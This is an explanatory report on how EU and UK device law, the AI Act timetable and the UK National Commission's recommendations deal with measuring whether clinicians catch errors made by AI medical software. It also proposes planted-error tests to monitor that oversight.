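The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the Act according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's summary gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety laws. The later date applies whether the AI is a whole product or part of one, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists medical devices in this group and gives their previous deadline as 2 August 2027.

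Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 13, 14 and 26, but Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter and are not delayed. This probably makes no practical difference for medical devices, because both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are delayed.

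Many products may still be exempt in 2028, because the Act largely excludes systems already on the market when the obligations begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A product launched in 2027 and barely changed afterwards could stay outside the rules for years. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules, COM(2025) 1023, that could remove more of these duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes the proposal as making device law the primary framework for these products. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's Annex I whose products are exempt from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission would instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed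 rules under device law.

This would spare manufacturers overlapping paperwork, but it would also remove the Article 26 duties on hospitals. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers and has no general equivalent of the duty to assign competent, supported overseers. If legislators adopt the proposal, they should put that duty in another law.

### Device surveillance that already applies

Until 2028, the main source of evidence in the EU is the surveillance that the Medical Device Regulation requires of manufacturers. They must actively gather data on each device's performance and safety throughout its life, and use the data to update their assessment of its risks and benefits. Their surveillance plans must include indicators and threshold values for that reassessment. If a manufacturer's risk file is based on clinicians catching 60% of errors, regulators could therefore suggest, without relying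 on the AI Act, that the manufacturer make the catch rate an indicator and investigate if it falls below 50%.

Manufacturers must also write periodic safety reports, at least every two years for Class IIa devices and every year for the higher classes. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if it involves a death or a serious threat to public health. They must also report any significant increase in the frequency of less serious incidents that could change the balance of risk and benefit.

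The EU's definition of an incident is slightly more helpful than the American definition of a malfunction, because it includes use errors due to a device's ergonomic features. If a radiologist misses a warning because it appears in small grey type, the manufacturer would struggle to blame only the user. The case is less clear if the radiologist believes a wrong answer shown on a well-designed screen. A drop in the share of the software's errors that radiologists catch is not an incident in itself, and the extra missed errors can contribute to a trend report only if somebody finds them.

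When the AI Act applies, manufacturers will be able to build the monitoring it requires into this existing system. They will still report injuries under device law. Manufacturers could then write one plan for both laws and use the catch rate as a risk indicator under the Medical Device Regulation and as evidence of effective oversight under the Act.

### What an authority could demand as proof

The national device regulator will normally enforce the AI Act for medical devices, as its market surveillance authority. It could ask the manufacturer for:

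- its assessment of the human oversight the product needs
- the performance measures and thresholds it set before testing
- its monitoring plan, the results so far and any logs it controls

The regulator could ask a hospital for its logs and for evidence that the people overseeing the software have suitable training and support. Under current device law, it can already demand a manufacturer's risk file and surveillance data and inspect the manufacturer's premises.

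A regulator could reasonably use these powers to ask how often clinicians catch wrong outputs, but neither law defines a catch rate, specifies how to measure one or sets a minimum. If a manufacturer responded with a survey in which users described the software as easy to override, the regulator would have no official figure to show that this was inadequate. Among manufacturers that did measure catch rates, one might report 85% from a one-day test in which half the outputs were wrong, while another might report 55% from blind re-reading of routine work, and the product with the lower figure could still have the better oversight.

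Parliament said the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. The Act presumes that products meeting an officially recognised standard comply with the requirements it covers. A standard for oversight would give manufacturers a clear target if it specified a test with real product errors. But if it accepted a checklist of warnings and buttons, the presumption could protect a manufacturer even when users of its product caught almost none of its errors.

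### British law and the National Commission

Great Britain's Post-market Surveillance Requirements regulations, made in 2024, took effect on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to have a surveillance plan for each device, report serious incidents and significant trends, and write periodic safety reports. The deadlines for reporting incidents are similar to the EU's. As in the EU, these duties fall on manufacturers, and none specifically requires them to measure human oversight. Products that aren't medical devices, including many note-writing tools, are exempt. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

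The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published 44 recommendations for changing this system on 10 September 2026. The MHRA had set up the commission a year earlier as an independent advisory body, so the recommendations have no legal force of their own. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The public supported AI in healthcare provided there was meaningful human oversight.

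The Commission's foreword in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes the public's challenge as finding a way for AI and humans each to do what they are good at. This aim is attractive but very close to the "MABA-MABA trap" that Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn about. People may be poorly suited to spotting rare errors.

Five of the Commission's themes matter most for keeping oversight effective.

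Shared responsibility would give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators separate duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* says that contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission wanted to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". A contract could state who measures the catch rate, who pays for the measurement and what happens if the rate falls.

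Contracts don't settle who pays when a patient is harmed. Patient Safety Learning reports that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed about whether the provider or the manufacturer should be liable. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink". However, Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection was disappointed that the Commission's report made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. If clinicians stay liable for errors they can't realistically catch, manufacturers have less reason to make those errors easier to see.

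Staged authorisation would let new models into use under close supervision before fuller approval. The MHRA compares it to learner drivers' L-plates. HTN reports that early deployment could involve partnerships with providers that have shown they are ready for AI. That is sensible for safety, but these hospitals probably support their reviewers better than most. If their reviewers catch 60% of errors and those at later hospitals catch 40%, a product could gain full authorisation on evidence that overstates its later safety. The MHRA should therefore measure the catch rate again after wider release. The same applies to plans to reduce review in stages, such as DeepX's.

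More regular performance reporting would include ways for manufacturers to report that a device is getting worse. If the reports covered only the software's accuracy, they would not show whether clinicians had stopped checking it. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked the MHRA to set expectations for monitoring improper use as well as drift, with triggers for escalation. A low catch rate could be one of those triggers.

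Human-factors guidance would help manufacturers allow for how people work in practice. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission recommendations* welcomes the proposal for this guidance and describes it as covering the development, design and testing of AI devices. Testing before sale can reveal a confusing screen, but not whether staff still read that screen after two years of nearly perfect output. The guidance should therefore also cover how manufacturers can repeat their user tests after deployment.

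Transparency for device users would give clinicians better information about the tools they oversee. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology working group, wants developers to be honest about uncertainty so that clinicians can judge when to question an output. The experiments on explanations suggest this will work only if the displayed uncertainty is higher when the software is wrong. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) describes a related recommendation that the MHRA introduce ways to identify deployed devices and their versions. Without that information, nobody could tell whether a change in the catch rate followed an update.

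### What the government has promised

The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) sets out initial next steps for each, but acceptance doesn't change the law. The table separates existing duties from promises, using the dates in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

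| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance plans, safety reports, incident and trend reports | Law in Great Britain since 16 June 2025 |
| AI Airlock phase 3 | Applications opened on 6 October 2026 |
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | Promised by December 2026 |
| Full timetable and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations | Promised by spring 2027 |
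| Consultation on which AI products are devices, and in which class | Promised to begin in 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | The government will explore it |
| Shared responsibility, performance reporting, human-factors guidance and transparency for users | Accepted, with a timetable to follow |

None of the MHRA's dated promises includes a measure of human oversight. The draft guidance on changes could come closest if it counts a planned reduction in review, or an unplanned fall in its quality, as a change that manufacturers must manage.

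Phase 3 of the Airlock is a better opportunity. It will test how to monitor and manage AI devices after deployment, and Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the results will inform future MHRA guidance. In phase 2, NHS England could not finish its test for over-reliance, partly because its tool had no established users. For phase 3, the MHRA could choose at least one product that already has established users, plant known errors in simulated cases, and compare the share of errors users catch with measures that are easier to collect, such as review time. Manufacturers could then learn whether those measures reveal a decline in the catch rate.

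### One falling catch rate in both systems

In a hypothetical example, a hospital plants 100 errors in its software's outputs in January 2027, and its clinicians catch 60. In June it plants 100 errors of the same kind, and they catch 40. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. The software hasn't changed and nobody knows of an injured patient, but if 2% of real outputs are wrong, clinicians probably now miss 120 errors in every 10,000 outputs, up from 80.

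| | EU now | EU under the AI Act | Great Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must measure the catch rate? | Nobody specifically | Nobody specifically, but the manufacturer must check that oversight remains effective | Nobody specifically |
| Must the hospital report the fall? | No general EU duty | Yes, if it has reason to think the software presents a risk | No duty to tell the MHRA |
| Must the manufacturer report it? | Only if it leads to a reportable incident, trend or safety action | Also if it shows that the product breaks the Act and presents a risk | Only if it leads to a reportable incident, trend or safety action |
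| Who can act? | The device regulator, mainly against the manufacturer | The device regulator, against the manufacturer or the hospital | The MHRA, mainly against the manufacturer |

At first, only the hospital would know. The manufacturer might see a slightly lower override rate but would have no strong reason to investigate, and the regulator would see nothing.

If the hospital tells the manufacturer, EU and UK device law both require the company to consider the result in its post-market surveillance. A company whose risk file assumes a 60% catch rate would have to recognise that 50% more errors are getting through than it had allowed for. It might send the planted cases to other hospitals to see whether the problem is widespread. If it then changed the device to prevent serious harm, it would have to notify the regulator. If it decided that the cause was only a staff shortage at one hospital,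 the regulator might never learn of the result.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authority if it has reason to think the software presents a risk beyond what is acceptable. Without an agreed minimum, the hospital could argue in good faith that a 40% catch rate was still acceptable. If the authority disagreed, it could order the hospital to correct the problem. The Act also provides for fines, although each country decides whether to fine public bodies.

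In Britain, hospital staff could report a poor test result to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme, but the scheme is designed for incidents, and staff may not see the result as one. The MHRA can make a manufacturer correct or withdraw a device, but it can't give a radiology department more staff. In England, understaffing is a matter for the hospital's managers and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can act when care is unsafe. The two regulators would need to share the test result because each controls only part of the remedy.

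These rules also discourage hospitals from measuring how often clinicians catch the software's errors, because a hospital that finds a poor result may have to report it, suspend a useful product or explain itself to an inspector. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the measurement wherever a manufacturer counts clinician review as a safeguard against serious harm, and by treating a first poor result as a reason to improve.

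### Matching the duty to the data and the means

Current EU and UK law gives most of the surveillance duty to the manufacturer, although the hospital has most of the evidence about whether review works. The hospital has the signed records, the patients' outcomes and control over its clinicians' time, while the manufacturer has the software versions, examples of real errors and, in some cases, logs from every site. The AI Act would involve the hospital more, but it doesn't guarantee that the manufacturer will get the records it needs.

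Moving the duty to hospitals would not solve this. Members of the National AI Commission discussed providers' ability to monitor products after sale, according to its minutes, and Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called NHS capacity "the real test". The Commission also recommended a toolbox to help providers assess their readiness and share ways of controlling risks. That would help a hospital organise an audit, but someone would still have to carry it out.

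Some suppliers already do part of this monitoring. Accurx, which makes note-writing software, told Healthcare Management that it reviews a random sample of notes every month for accuracy and safety. A hospital's contract could also let Accurx compare its drafts with the signed notes, which would show how many errors clinicians removed.

For planted-error tests, the manufacturer could supply real errors from its product, an independent body could choose which to use, and the hospital could insert them into simulated records. The hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator would receive the results. Reviewing 93 planted errors at three minutes each would take clinicians less than five hours, a small fraction of the time an expert would need to re-read ordinary outputs. A small hospital could manage that over a year, and the manufacturer could reasonably pay for the clinicians' time if its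 safety case depends on the review.
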